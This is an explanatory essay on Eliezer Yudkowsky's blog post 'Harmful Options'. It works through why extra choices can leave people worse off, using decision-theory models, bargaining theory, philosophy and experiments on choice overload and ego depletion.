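# Yudkowsky's "Harmful Options": when more choices make people worse off

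## What does "Harmful Options" say, and where does it come from?

*Harmful Options* is a short essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that offering people an extra choice can leave them worse off, even if they turn it down. It appeared on 25 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human thinking and how to correct for them. The essay contradicts the common assumption, in economics and in ordinary life, that an option you don't want can't hurt you because you don't have to take it.

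Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and human rationality. His work is supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, the blog began in November 2006 and had a few dozen authors, though Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky posted there daily from August 2007 to May 2009 and later moved his old posts to a new site, Less Wrong. In late 2008 he and Hanson debated at length on the blog how suddenly machine intelligence might take off. As that debate wound down, Yudkowsky began the Fun Theory sequence, which ran from mid-December to late January and asked what a good future would be like to live in. George Orwell had complained that writers can't imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live, and the sequence is an attempt to do better.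 "Harmful Options" comes about a week in. It is about how easily a designer of utopias can make the mistake of adding many choices and trusting people to ignore the ones they don't want.

### Why extra options ought to be harmless

The post starts from *The Paradox of Choice*, a book by the psychologist Barry Schwartz about how more choices can make people less happy. Yudkowsky says in his first sentence that he hasn't read the book, only some of the research behind it, so the post is mostly his own account of why Schwartz's claim might be true.

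Yudkowsky first gives the opposing intuition, that having more options shouldn't leave a rational agent worse off. If you have X and someone offers you Y, which you know is worse, you can keep X. More available actions should therefore mean more power. He adds that an ideal agent who regretted an extra option would be at odds with its own way of deciding. His example is Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about boxes filled by a very reliable predictor, which he had discussed that January in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*.

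This intuition rests on the principle that adding an option to a menu never makes the chooser worse off, which economists call monotonicity. The reasoning, which the post leaves informal, needs three premises.

1. Adding an option leaves the value of the old options as it was.
2. The agent can rank all the options correctly, at no cost.
3. The agent takes the option it ranks highest.

If the agent ranks correctly and takes the best, a menu is worth exactly as much as the best thing on it. If the old options keep their value, the old best is still there after the addition. The new best is then either the same item or something better. Write *u* for the value of an option, *M* for the original menu and *y* for the addition:

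$$\max_{x \in M \cup \{y\}} u(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in M} u(x)$$

This holds however bad *y* is. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose among "opportunity sets", menus from which they will later pick a single item, and who regard a set as at least as good as any of its subsets. He also allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either one alone, which makes sense for someone unsure of their future tastes. If a diner booking a table for next week doesn't know whether she will want fish or steak, a restaurant with both is better than a restaurant with only one, even though she will order only one dish. In Yudkowsky's more interesting examples, by contrast, an option makes people worse off even though they don't choose it.

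### Agents that have to pay for thinking

Yudkowsky accepts the intuition that extra options can't hurt, but only for "extremely idealized rationalists, or rationalists in extremely idealized situations". A bounded agent needs time, effort or computation to compare options. He gives the example of a chess program. If the rules allowed it no move except the one that wins, a single line of Python would be enough to make it unbeatable. With the thirty or so legal moves of an ordinary middle game, the program would need some way of searching through them. Even if every added move is worse than the winning one, finding that out takes computing time, and if time is short, the program may play the wrong move.

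What fails here is free ranking. A commenter under the post put the cost in terms of information: picking consistently from 64 dishes takes at least 6 bits, since 64 is two to the sixth power. When he eats with four other people he waits for them to order and copies one of them, which brings it down to 2 bits. (This assumes that his friends' orders are a decent guide to what he would like.)

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had missed a simpler problem. Adding a second tiger to a blind choice between a lady and a tiger makes the chooser worse off, because the chance of getting a tiger rises from one half to two thirds, however much computing power the chooser has. That is correct, but the intuition Yudkowsky stated covered only a worse option that the agent *knows* to be worse. The example does show why that condition matters. Ranking options without effort requires accurate information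 as well as unlimited computing power, and real people are often short of both.

Yudkowsky then turns to human beings, and interrupts himself to ask whether the reader would rather finish the post or watch a "surprising video". The link led to a Rick Astley song, a common internet prank at the time. It works as a joke about temptation because the offer is itself a harmful option, given to someone who was doing fine without it. One reader objected that the trick would also catch an ideal rationalist, because it depends on making an option look better than it is. That seems right for anyone who clicked in good faith, since poor information led them to overrate the video. The problem for a reader who guessed what was coming and clicked anyway is much closer to weakness of will.

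### Desserts, cars and cookies

As Yudkowsky understands it, Schwartz's main subject is the satisfaction people lose when they have more options and can take only one. He explains this by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, and gives the ratio as between 2 and 2.5. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen passes up thirteen others, compared with one on a menu of two. If she feels each as a loss, the longer menu leaves her less happy with whatever she eats. Yudkowsky says he orders dessert quickly and puts the menu away so that he doesn't look at the other items.

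The step from loss aversion to this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that diners add up their regrets across the menu, at least to some extent. If each dessert is worth 1 and each one passed up counts as a loss of 2, the short menu comes to 1 − 2 = −1 and the long one to 1 − 26 = −25, which seems implausibly low for a good dessert list. But the diner could have had only one of the other thirteen desserts in place of the one she got. If she minds only about the best dessert she missed, both menus come to −1 and the length of the list makes no difference. Whether real people add up their regrets is a question for experiments, and the post cites no particular study of it.

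In the luxury car example, the extra options do harm through comparison. The car looks great next to a Crown Victoria, a plain Ford sedan. Next to a wider range, it is slower than the Ferrari, more expensive than the Saab 9-5, less fuel-efficient than the Prius and not quite as good-looking as the Mustang. It could still be the best car overall for this buyer. But each rival beats it on a different attribute, and there is no common scale for weighing those losses against its advantages, so the buyer comes away with a list of ways the car falls short. A car that was worse in every respect ought to make the luxury car look better, and one commenter did report enjoying his choices most when nearly all the alternatives were plainly bad.

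In both examples, the chooser may pick the right item and take home the same dessert or car as before, but enjoy it less. The premise that fails is that adding options leaves the value of the existing ones unchanged. This premise is easy to overlook because a slice of cake seems so obviously the same whatever else is on the trolley.

Yudkowsky next recalls an experiment, without naming it, in which people who were offered a cookie and refused did worse on later mental tests than both people who ate one and people who were never offered one. He takes this to show that resisting temptation uses up mental energy. The person who refuses can easily rank her options and acts on her preference not to eat the cookie, but sticking to that decision takes effort. Going without a cookie while one sits on the table is worse than going without one in an empty room, so here too the added option makes an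 existing one worse.

### Options that do harm while nobody takes them

Some choices hurt whichever way they go. Yudkowsky briefly mentions the trolley problems of moral philosophy, in one of which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pushes a heavy man onto the tracks to stop it. He also mentions *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a mother arriving at Auschwitz must say which of her two children will live. He doesn't explain how the extra option causes the harm, but it is fairly clear in the trolley case. If the bystander could push the man but stands still, she has allowed five deaths. That is much harder to live with than witnessing a terrible accident she had no way to stop, even though she does the same thing physically in both cases.

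The most original example in the post is about video games. In "High Challenge", six days earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that making a game easier doesn't always make it better, and that a game made as easy as possible would just show "YOU WIN" forever. Now he imagines a game that keeps its long, difficult path but adds a side corridor that bypasses every enemy, leads straight to the end of the level, and supplies all the items and experience the player would have earned along the way. The corridor is always visible out of the corner of the player's eye, but he refuses to use it, knowing it would cheat him of what he paid for. Yudkowsky asks whether the game wouldn't still be less fun when there was always an easier way than shooting each alien and making each decision.

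Readers later supplied real examples. One played *Skyrim* on a high difficulty setting, which players can lower at any time, and was tempted to lower it after every hard battle. Another pointed to *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where ventilation shafts run around almost every obstacle. These are anecdotes, and plenty of people play happily on "hard" with "easy" one menu away. But they distinguish two problems that the corridor example combines. The *Skyrim* player describes temptation, as in the cookie example. The complaint about *Deus Ex* is that the shafts undermine the rest of the game even for a player with perfect self-control who never uses them, because a player who can go around the guards no longer has to get past them.

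Yudkowsky then takes this to the extreme, imagining a Devil who follows someone around and makes their life miserable just by offering them things they never accept. Stories about deals with the Devil are usually about what the wisher must give in return, but this Devil never has to grant a wish. He only has to be able to, because otherwise his victim would have no reason to wonder about the life she had turned down.

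Yudkowsky waits until the end to discuss options that people take but shouldn't. He points to the large literature on reproducible errors of judgement, and to akrasia, or weakness of will. The argument for monotonicity fails in both cases, but at different steps. Biased people rank the options wrongly and then take their top choice, while akratic people rank them correctly but take something else. Yudkowsky says he isn't suggesting that governments should always ban temptations. He closes by asking, without answering, whether a mind that could foresee such mistakes with certainty would be kind to offer the choice.

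### Which premise does the work

Most of the human examples, from the desserts to the Devil, concern the premise that old options keep their value. This complicates Yudkowsky's division of agents. He moves from the ideal agent to the bounded one to the human being, as if each were open to more harm because it was further from perfect rationality. That fits the chess program and the predictable mistakes, and probably the cookie, since an agent with no weakness of will wouldn't have to struggle. It doesn't fit the corridor. A perfectly rational player who likes overcoming real obstacles would instantly pick her best option, but that option would now be a duller game. Her reasoning would be sound, and she would still be worse off because she cares about something that depends on which options are available.

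A defender of monotonicity can answer that "finishing the level" and "finishing the level beside an easy corridor" are two different options. On that description, the game's designer replaced the old level with a worse one when he added the corridor, so the case is no counterexample. The reply is consistent, but it makes the principle much less useful. Anyone who wants to reassure people that an extra choice can't hurt them must first check that it leaves their other options unchanged, which was the point in dispute.

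*Harmful Options* leaves out an important kind of harm, in which an extra option hurts a person by changing what other people do. For example, the other side may press a negotiator for a concession because it knows she is free to make it. The post never mentions bargaining or Thomas Schelling, the economist most associated with this strategic argument against extra options.

Yudkowsky condensed the essay to a paragraph a month later in *31 Laws of Fun* (January 2009), which summarizes the whole sequence for people who want to write about a world worth living in. The paragraph omits the chess program, the cookie and the trolley, and merges the desserts and the cars into the single claim that when choices differ along many dimensions and people can take only one, they tend to dwell on the options they gave up. It keeps the remark about predictable mistakes and turns the corridor into a road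 around a challenge, which makes the challenge feel less real even to someone who diligently refuses the road. It adds that extra options are especially doubtful when they are things people couldn't do for themselves. Yudkowsky also warns writers not to count more choice as an improvement simply because "people can always just say no". He writes that this sounds reassuring to a reader outside the story but might not be much fun to live with.

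## Can an extra option hurt someone who chooses well?

The reassurance that people can always say no to an extra option is sound as long as saying no doesn't leave them worse off. Yudkowsky's examples suggest several ways it might, but he doesn't work them out, and a sceptic could suspect that a sensible enough chooser would avoid any loss. Small numerical examples make this easier to check. In each one, the chooser does as well as anyone could with the options available, so any loss comes from the options themselves.

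### Paying to look

Suppose every dish on a menu is worth something between 0 and 1 to a diner, with all values equally likely, and finding out what any one dish is worth costs her 0.05 in time and effort. The best of *n* such dishes is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. If she examines all of them before ordering, she can expect

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.05n$$

That comes to 0.57 for two dishes, 0.60 for three and 0.23 for fourteen. The third dish raises the expected best by 0.083, more than the 0.05 lost by looking at it. The fourth adds exactly 0.05, which leaves the net value unchanged, and every dish after that lowers it.

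But she doesn't have to read the whole menu. She can look at only three of the fourteen dishes and get the same 0.60 as she would from a three-dish menu. She does better still if she looks at the dishes one at a time and stops at the first worth 0.68 or more. At 0.68, the average gain from another look only equals the 0.05 she loses by looking.

| Dishes on the menu | Examines all of them | Stops at the first worth 0.68 |
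|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

The long menu is the best of the three for a diner who is free to stop. One commenter under *Harmful Options* argued that new options harm a rational agent because she must explore some of them to avoid missing out. The table suggests otherwise, because she explores only when she expects exploring to leave her better off. The effort of evaluating options harms her only if ignoring them also has a downside.

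An extra option can hurt when the chooser can't tell which options to ignore. If one chess move out of thirty wins and a program can't identify it without a search, finding it takes about fifteen looks on average. If each look subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, the search uses up more than three quarters of a win worth 1. A program that can already tell the winning move from the twenty-nine added ones would play it without searching. The second tiger in the blind choice of doors does harm in the same way, and only if the chooser doesn't know which door is new. If she is told that the new door is the red one, she can pick between the other two and keep her even chance of the lady.

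The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's well-known essay *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) argues against the view that a rational person should always prefer more choices, but it leaves out cases like this. Annegarn explains in *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* (2014) that Dworkin excludes situations where extra options lower the odds of success, such as betting on a race with more horses. Dworkin wants to know whether choice can do harm when other things are equal.

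An extra option can also hurt someone who ignores it, because the offer may already have interrupted them. In *Choices are Bad*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that a choice forces people to stop what they are doing and compare, which often makes them lose their train of thought. Unlike the diner, who can leave the other eleven dishes unread, someone deep in work has already heard the question before they can decide to ignore it. Mowshowitz also thinks that comparing options makes the chosen one less satisfying. A free Snickers bar that you value at a dollar feels like a free dollar, but if the alternative is a bag of M&Ms worth 60 cents, the same bar may feel like a gain of only 40 cents. This second effect is a psychological claim, and it needs evidence much more than the claim about interruption does.

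### Salad next to cake

Economists have a precise version of Yudkowsky's cookie, the option that takes effort to refuse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and a dish at lunchtime, when she is. Each dish has a considered value *u*, which is what she thinks of it in the morning, and a temptation value *v*, which is how strongly she craves it at lunch. A menu *A* is then worth

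$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

At lunch she orders the dish with the highest *u* + *v*, a compromise between her judgement and her craving. If another dish tempts her more than the one she orders, the difference in *v* is the effort of resisting it.

Let salad have *u* = 4 and *v* = 0, and cake *u* = 1 and *v* = 2. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 4 to her. If it serves both, she still orders salad, because its *u* + *v* is 4 and cake's is 3. But the menu is now worth only 4 − 2 = 2, because she has to resist the cake to eat the same lunch as before.

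If the cake were more tempting, with *v* = 5, it would score 6 to the salad's 4. She would give in, and the menu would be worth 6 − 5 = 1, the same as cake alone. A diner's preferences among restaurants therefore show whether she expects to resist. Either way, she likes a salad-only menu best. She also prefers a menu with both dishes to one with only cake if she expects to resist, but is indifferent between them if she expects to give in. For someone who feels no temptation, *v* is zero for every option, so a menu is worth the highest *u* on it. This is the ordinary rule, under which extra options are harmless.

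Earlier economists, starting with Robert Strotz in 1955, modelled temptation by treating the morning diner and the lunchtime diner as two selves with different preferences. On that view, taking the cake away is never a clear improvement, because the lunchtime self wanted it. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences all day and is clearly better off without the cake.

Their model gives less support to the idea that harm grows with the length of the menu. Only the most tempting item counts, so a biscuit with *v* = 1 would make the diner no worse off once the cake is there. Gul and Pesendorfer chose this assumption to stay close to the standard theory, and they accept that temptation might build up across a larger menu. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) extends the theory differently, by making each additional bit of resistance harder than the last. In these models,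 a diner who orders the right lunch can still be worse off for having had to resist the cake. That loss is coherent, but experiments would have to establish whether real people suffer it when they refuse a cookie.

### Being known to be able to pay

Thomas Schelling's examples don't depend on any flaw in the chooser, so they avoid a possible objection to the diner example, that the diner isn't a good chooser because an ideal one wouldn't crave the cake. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) looked at negotiations in which more for one side means less for the other, and argued that in these "weakness is often strength".

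One of his examples is a man who wants a house worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, he can hold out for nearly that much. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and if he would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, he accepts $16,000. The buyer may have saved as much as $4,000 by ruining an option he would otherwise have used.

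Schelling says this works only if the seller knows about the bet and can't pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from it. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself in the same way to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale and both men lose.

Extortion is the same problem seen from the victim's side. Suppose an extortionist can do a woman 60 worth of harm and demands 40 to leave her alone. If she can pay, she should, because losing 40 is better than losing 60. If he knows she can't pay, he has nothing to gain by threatening her, so he doesn't, and she loses nothing. Being able to pay therefore leaves her 40 worse off, even though she chose correctly.

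If she can't pay but he doesn't know it, he may threaten her anyway, and then she suffers the full 60. If anyone who can pay always gets a threat, being unable to pay is better on average only when the chance of a mistaken threat is below two thirds, since two thirds of 60 is 40. Practical versions of the trick therefore come with a notice. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock system. He also includes bank vault time locks and the compulsory secret ballot, which protects voters from bribes and threats by leaving them unable to prove how they voted. He even suggests a law to confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives at once, so that the kidnapper has nobody to send his demand to, though he admits this may be impractical.

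### Options that are awkward to refuse

Someone who has no wish to exploit you can do similar damage by inviting you to dinner. In *Against the Right to Die*, the philosopher J. David Velleman (1992) points out that before he invites you, you can miss his dinner by default, but afterwards you can't stay away without refusing. Suppose an evening at home is worth 5 to you, the dinner 4, and an evening at home after turning him down 3. The invitation takes you from 5 to 4. You are right to accept and also to wish he hadn't asked. He couldn't have avoided the problem by first asking whether you wanted to be invited, because that question would have been just as awkward.

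Velleman applies this to euthanasia. He believes some patients are morally entitled to help in dying, and he assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly. He worries that a formal right to die would take away the possibility of staying alive by default. Other people might then see a patient's survival as her own decision and expect her to justify it, which could be very hard for someone who depends on them for care and company. In a later version of *Against the Right to Die*, he compares this to duelling in a society obsessed with honour. A man loses his reputation by declining a duel only where he could have fought one, so legalizing duels would give people reasons to fight that they didn't have before. He denies that his argument is paternalistic, because the harm comes from the offer and not from any mistake the patient might make.

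The argument relies on a guess about how families and friends would behave, and it leaves out the option's benefits. Velleman partly accepts both points. He grants that some patients would rightly welcome the option, and he does not give a final verdict on the policy.

Dworkin had already described several harms of this sort. Once a person knows she has a choice, she is held responsible even for failing to choose. She may also face pressure from others. If parents can determine the sex of their child, relatives who want a grandson can pressure them to have a boy. Mowshowitz gives an everyday example of blame. If you bring a Snickers bar to share, you are the nice person who brought candy, but if you picked it over the M&Ms, it's your fault that there are no M&Ms. He also argues that people communicate through their choices, which is why those who don't want to go to a party are glad of heavy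 rain that lets them stay at home without sending the host a message.

People can also be hurt by the options others have. Dworkin observes that when the law allows divorce, even a couple who would never use it can no longer have a marriage that both of them know to be permanent. The political philosopher John Rawls had argued that people designing a just society would want as much liberty as possible, since nobody has to use a liberty he doesn't want. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, summarizes Dworkin's reply as saying that everyone else gets the liberty too, and I may object to that even if I never use mine. For example, someone who wants the whole town to share a day of rest loses it when shops are allowed to open that day, whatever she does herself.

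### The second box

Yudkowsky's test case for the ideal agent is Newcomb's Problem. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if he expected you to take both. You choose after he has made his prediction and filled the boxes.

In the *Harmful Options* version, the agent at first has to take box B alone. Someone then gives her the option of taking both. Yudkowsky thinks an ideal agent shouldn't regret having this option. On his view, she would still take only B. A perfect predictor would expect this, so she would get the million with or without the extra option.

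Causal decision theorists, who judge an action by what it causes, think she should take both boxes. Their contents are fixed by the time she chooses, so taking both gives her $1,000 more whatever is in box B. An agent who reasons this way finds B empty and leaves with $1,000. If she had been restricted to box B and the predictor had known it, she would have left with a million. She ought to have paid up to $999,000, before he made his prediction, to have the option of taking both removed.

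Her defence is that she regrets having the option, not the choice she made. By the time she chose, the predictor had already left box B empty because of what he expected from someone with her options, and leaving the $1,000 behind wouldn't have put money in it. Velleman describes a night cashier in a similar position. Robbers target him because he can open the safe. With a gun pointed at him, he is right to open it, and he can consistently wish that he had never been able to.

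Yudkowsky's side has a good answer, which is that robbers would leave a cashier alone if they could see that he would never open the safe, even at gunpoint. He would be as safe as if he had no key. Likewise, if an extortionist knows that someone will never pay, that person is as safe as someone who can't. So an agent with the right policy loses nothing by having the option, provided others can read that policy perfectly.

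Yudkowsky's claim that an extra option cannot hurt an ideal agent also requires an ideal predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about people who have a free choice, and always right about people who can only take box B. An agent who is certain to take one box gets $1,000,000 when she has no alternative. Once she is free to take both, the predictor mistakes her for a two-boxer one time in a hundred, and her average falls to $990,000. She has made no error and decides the way Yudkowsky recommends, yet she would be $10,000 better off on average without the second option.

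### Are these really extra options?

When Less Wrong readers reread old posts in January 2013, one objected that Yudkowsky's simple intuition fails whenever other agents are watching. If A turns down an offer, B learns something about A that A may not want B to know. Another reader replied that the offer does more than add an option, much as a defender of monotonicity would say about the easy corridor. In his view, A used to have X but now has to choose between X with B knowing that A prefers X, and Y with B knowing that A prefers Y, so the original X is no longer available. He added that other agents are just part of the universe and shouldn't need a special rule.

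This reply fits most of the cases above. Salad next to cake isn't the same as salad alone. Once the extortion victim can pay, being left in peace is no longer an option. Even the blog post *Making Suicide an Option* (2009), which calls Velleman's argument fascinating, says that the invitation replaces staying at home by default with the different and less desirable option of staying at home by refusing. The reply fits the two tigers less well, because what lies behind each of the original doors is unchanged and the chooser has only lost track of which doors they are.

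The reply is as consistent here as it was for the corridor, but its drawback is easier to see. "Salad from a menu with only salad" can never appear on a longer menu. If every addition replaces all the old options with new ones, a rule about what happens when the old options stay the same never applies, so no one can use it to decide whether to accept an addition.

People do have to choose between longer and shorter menus. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner will walk further to reach the restaurant without cake, however we describe the salad. She has good reason to choose the shorter menu, as do the buyer who arranges his bet and the bank that installs a time lock.

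The principle is still a reasonable default for an option that a person can recognize and ignore without effort, if it doesn't tempt her or change how others treat her. An extra typeface in a word processor is probably such an option.

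## Do experiments show that more choice makes people worse off?

An extra option can hurt someone who chooses well, but invented examples can't show how often this happens or whether real diners are bothered by the desserts they didn't order. Most of the relevant experiments are about choice overload, the hypothesis that having more options makes people less satisfied with their choice or less willing to choose at all.

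### Jam and chocolate

The most famous experiment took place in an upscale grocery store. In *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper describe setting up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams and giving everyone who came over a coupon for a dollar off a jar. According to *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024), 60 per cent of passers-by stopped at the large display and 40 per cent at the small one. But 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with only 3 per cent at the large one. That makes 12 buyers for every hundred people who walked past 6 jams, and about 2 for every hundred who walked past 24.

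The jam study measured sales, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about satisfaction, and a shopper who leaves without jam may be content. In another of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments, which is closer to the dessert menu example, people chose a chocolate from a selection of either 6 or 30. Those with 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but also harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 in the other group. When offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 48 per cent of the people who had seen 6 chocolates accepted, compared with 12 per cent of those who had seen 30.

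Other researchers had trouble getting the same results. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in a German supermarket and found practically no difference. Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study in a laboratory and found none either. They and Peter Todd then gathered every experiment they could find, published or not. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. Each effect size was the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, with positive values where the larger menu did worse. The average was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.12, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

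An average near zero could mean that menu size makes no difference, or that larger menus help some people and hurt others. The results varied more than chance would explain, which points to the second possibility. But most of the excess variation disappeared when Scheibehenne and colleagues left out the six highest and six lowest results.

Some experiments suggest who gets hurt. Alexander Chernev found that people who had an ideal chocolate in mind did better with 16 chocolates than with 4 (an effect of −0.36), while people without one did worse (0.72). Greifeneder and two colleagues had people choose from 6 or 30 pencils. With one attribute to consider, the larger selection did no harm (−0.12), but with six it did a lot of harm (0.81). They saw the same pattern with MP3 players. These samples were small, but the result fits Yudkowsky's example of the luxury car.

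### A dispute over the average

Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman objected in the same issue of the journal that an overall average combines results that aren't comparable. If people with settled tastes gain from having many options and people without them lose, the average hides both effects.

In *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) answered that they had originally left out people with prior preferences and people choosing under time pressure, and had added them because the journal's reviewers, one of whom had co-written the objection, asked them to. Without those groups the average was 0.04. The highest figure they got, after also dropping all their own experiments, was 0.14, and its interval still included zero. They also pointed out that participants had no strong preferences or expertise in 58 of the 63 comparisons, so overload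 should have appeared in most of them if unfamiliar options were enough to cause it. They worried that critics could protect the hypothesis from any failed test by adding another condition afterwards.

That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out conditions that hold up across many studies. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, looked for them in 99 observations covering 7,202 people. They concluded that overload depends on four things:

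- how difficult the task is, for example because time is short or each option has many attributes
- how hard the options are to compare, especially when none is clearly best
- how unsure people are of what they want
- what they are trying to do, since someone who has to buy something is in a different position from someone browsing.

Once they took these into account, the overall effect was statistically significant. They also found that researchers could use satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option interchangeably as measures of overload. But McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a statistical model that handles several measures at once and found that overload varied substantially with the measure as well as with the conditions, so it is risky to treat jam sales as evidence of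 how much people enjoy their jam.

The disagreement is narrower than the two averages suggest, because Scheibehenne and colleagues had always allowed that overload might occur reliably under particular conditions. The luxury car is probably a better place to look for it than an ordinary dessert menu, because car buyers have to compare features such as fuel economy, while most people already know whether they like cheesecake.

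How options are presented also matters. In experiments that Misuraca and colleagues review, people choosing from 24 mobile phones showed signs of overload only when the phones had no brand names. Sorting a long list into categories also helped, even when the categories were just called A and B.

### Could the usual test miss it?

The economists Dean, Ravindran and Stoye argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) that the standard experiment is bad at detecting overload. They start from the 12 per cent of people who bought from the table with 6 jams. If every jam has the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, about 40 per cent should buy from a table with 24, because 1 − 0.88⁴ is 0.40. If overload then drove away more than half of those buyers and left 15 per cent, the larger display would still look more successful in the usual comparison, since 15 is more than 12.

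Real tastes aren't independent in this way, so the 40 per cent is only an illustration. To show that the problem arises in practice, Dean and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,832 people recruited online. Each option was a sum of four numbers written out in words, and participants earned 50 cents for every point in the option they chose. A default option worth 7 points was already selected at the top of the screen. Of the twelve other options, two were worth more than the default, one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Everyone chose once from the full set and nine times from smaller sets, each with the default and one or two other options.

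People kept the default 22 per cent of the time in the full set and 71 per cent of the time in the smaller ones. This doesn't rule out overload, because most of the smaller sets contained nothing better than the default, so keeping it was correct. In five of the smaller sets, people kept the default significantly less often than in the full set, even after a strict correction for making 78 comparisons. Everything in those five sets was also in the full set, so some people who would have picked a sum from a short list settled for the default when the list was long.

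This is very close to Yudkowsky's chess program. The participants couldn't tell which sums to ignore without adding them up. They may have been sensible to stop adding, and Dean and colleagues think a decision to save effort plausibly explains the result. The researchers chose a task that was likely to cause overload, so their experiment is evidence that the usual test can miss the effect, but not that the effect is common in shops.

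### What a missed dessert costs

Yudkowsky explained the dessert case by loss aversion, and his figure for how much more losses weigh than equal gains, 2 to 2.5 times, now looks a little high. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Alexander Brown and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 papers and found an average just under 2. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues got about 1.3 from a smaller group of studies on risky choices.

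Whether a dessert you didn't order counts as a loss matters more than the exact number. Many of these studies ask people to risk losing money, whereas the diner never had the other thirteen desserts. If each of them counted as a full loss at double weight, she would be worse off choosing between two desserts than being offered none. Hardly anyone feels worse off for being offered cake or ice cream.

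The inference can survive on a much weaker premise. Suppose the diner minds only about the best dessert she missed, and missing it hurts *r* times as much as eating it would have pleased her. As before, let values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the best of *n* desserts is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, but let reading the menu cost nothing. The second best is worth (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so her satisfaction is

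$$\frac{n - r(n-1)}{n+1}$$

When *r* is one half, this comes to 0.5 however long the menu is. Longer menus make her happier if *r* is smaller and less happy if it is larger. At *r* = 1, her satisfaction falls from 0.33 with two desserts to 0.07 with fourteen. This happens even if she doesn't add up thirteen regrets, because the dessert she missed is better when the menu is longer. Scheibehenne and colleagues list this among the explanations for overload.

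So in this simple model, Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if missing a dessert hurts more than half as much as eating it would please. Loss aversion experiments measure how people feel about losing something they have or money they might have to pay, so they don't settle whether that is true. The experiments on chocolates are more relevant, but their results are mixed.

### The cookie nobody refused

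The cookie study Yudkowsky half-remembered is probably one that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998. They asked students to skip a meal and sat them in a room that smelled of baking, with a bowl of radishes and a bowl of chocolates and freshly baked cookies. They told some to eat only from the sweet bowl and others only radishes. Everyone then worked on a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the cookie eaters after 19, and a third group, who had seen no food, after 21.

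Yudkowsky remembered the pattern correctly, but nobody in this experiment turned down a cookie they were free to eat, since the radish eaters were following an instruction. The experiment also measured persistence rather than mental performance, and giving up early on an impossible puzzle isn't obviously the worse result.

Baumeister's explanation was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. Large replications have given it little support. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated tests in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found an average effect of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs, who had done much of the earlier work supporting the idea, led another replication in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants and found an effect of 0.06. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

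Neither project used cookies, so neither directly refutes the original result, but they leave little reason to think that refusing a cookie makes people worse at tests. These results matter less for Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, because resisting the cake could still spoil her lunch without making her worse at puzzles afterwards.

### Choices left open and choices forced on people

The experiment closest to Yudkowsky's always-visible corridor comes from Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert's *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Photography students made two prints and gave one up. Some could change their minds over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Those who could still swap liked the print they had kept less than those who couldn't. Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people talk themselves into liking what they are stuck with, and do this less when they can still change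 it. Students asked to predict their feelings didn't predict this difference.

The photograph study is a good example of an option lowering the value of something people already have. It differs from Yudkowsky's corridor in an important way, because the student might still wonder whether the other print was better, while Yudkowsky's player is sure he prefers the hard route. The study therefore supports his general point more than it supports the corridor example.

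*Tragic Choices* (Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) examines a forced choice through interviews with parents in the United States and France whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had generally made the decision themselves, whereas in France the doctors usually made it. The American parents expressed more guilt and distress. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also asked people to imagine themselves in such a case. Those who imagined making the decision felt worse than those who imagined a doctor making it, but they were still reluctant to give the choice up.

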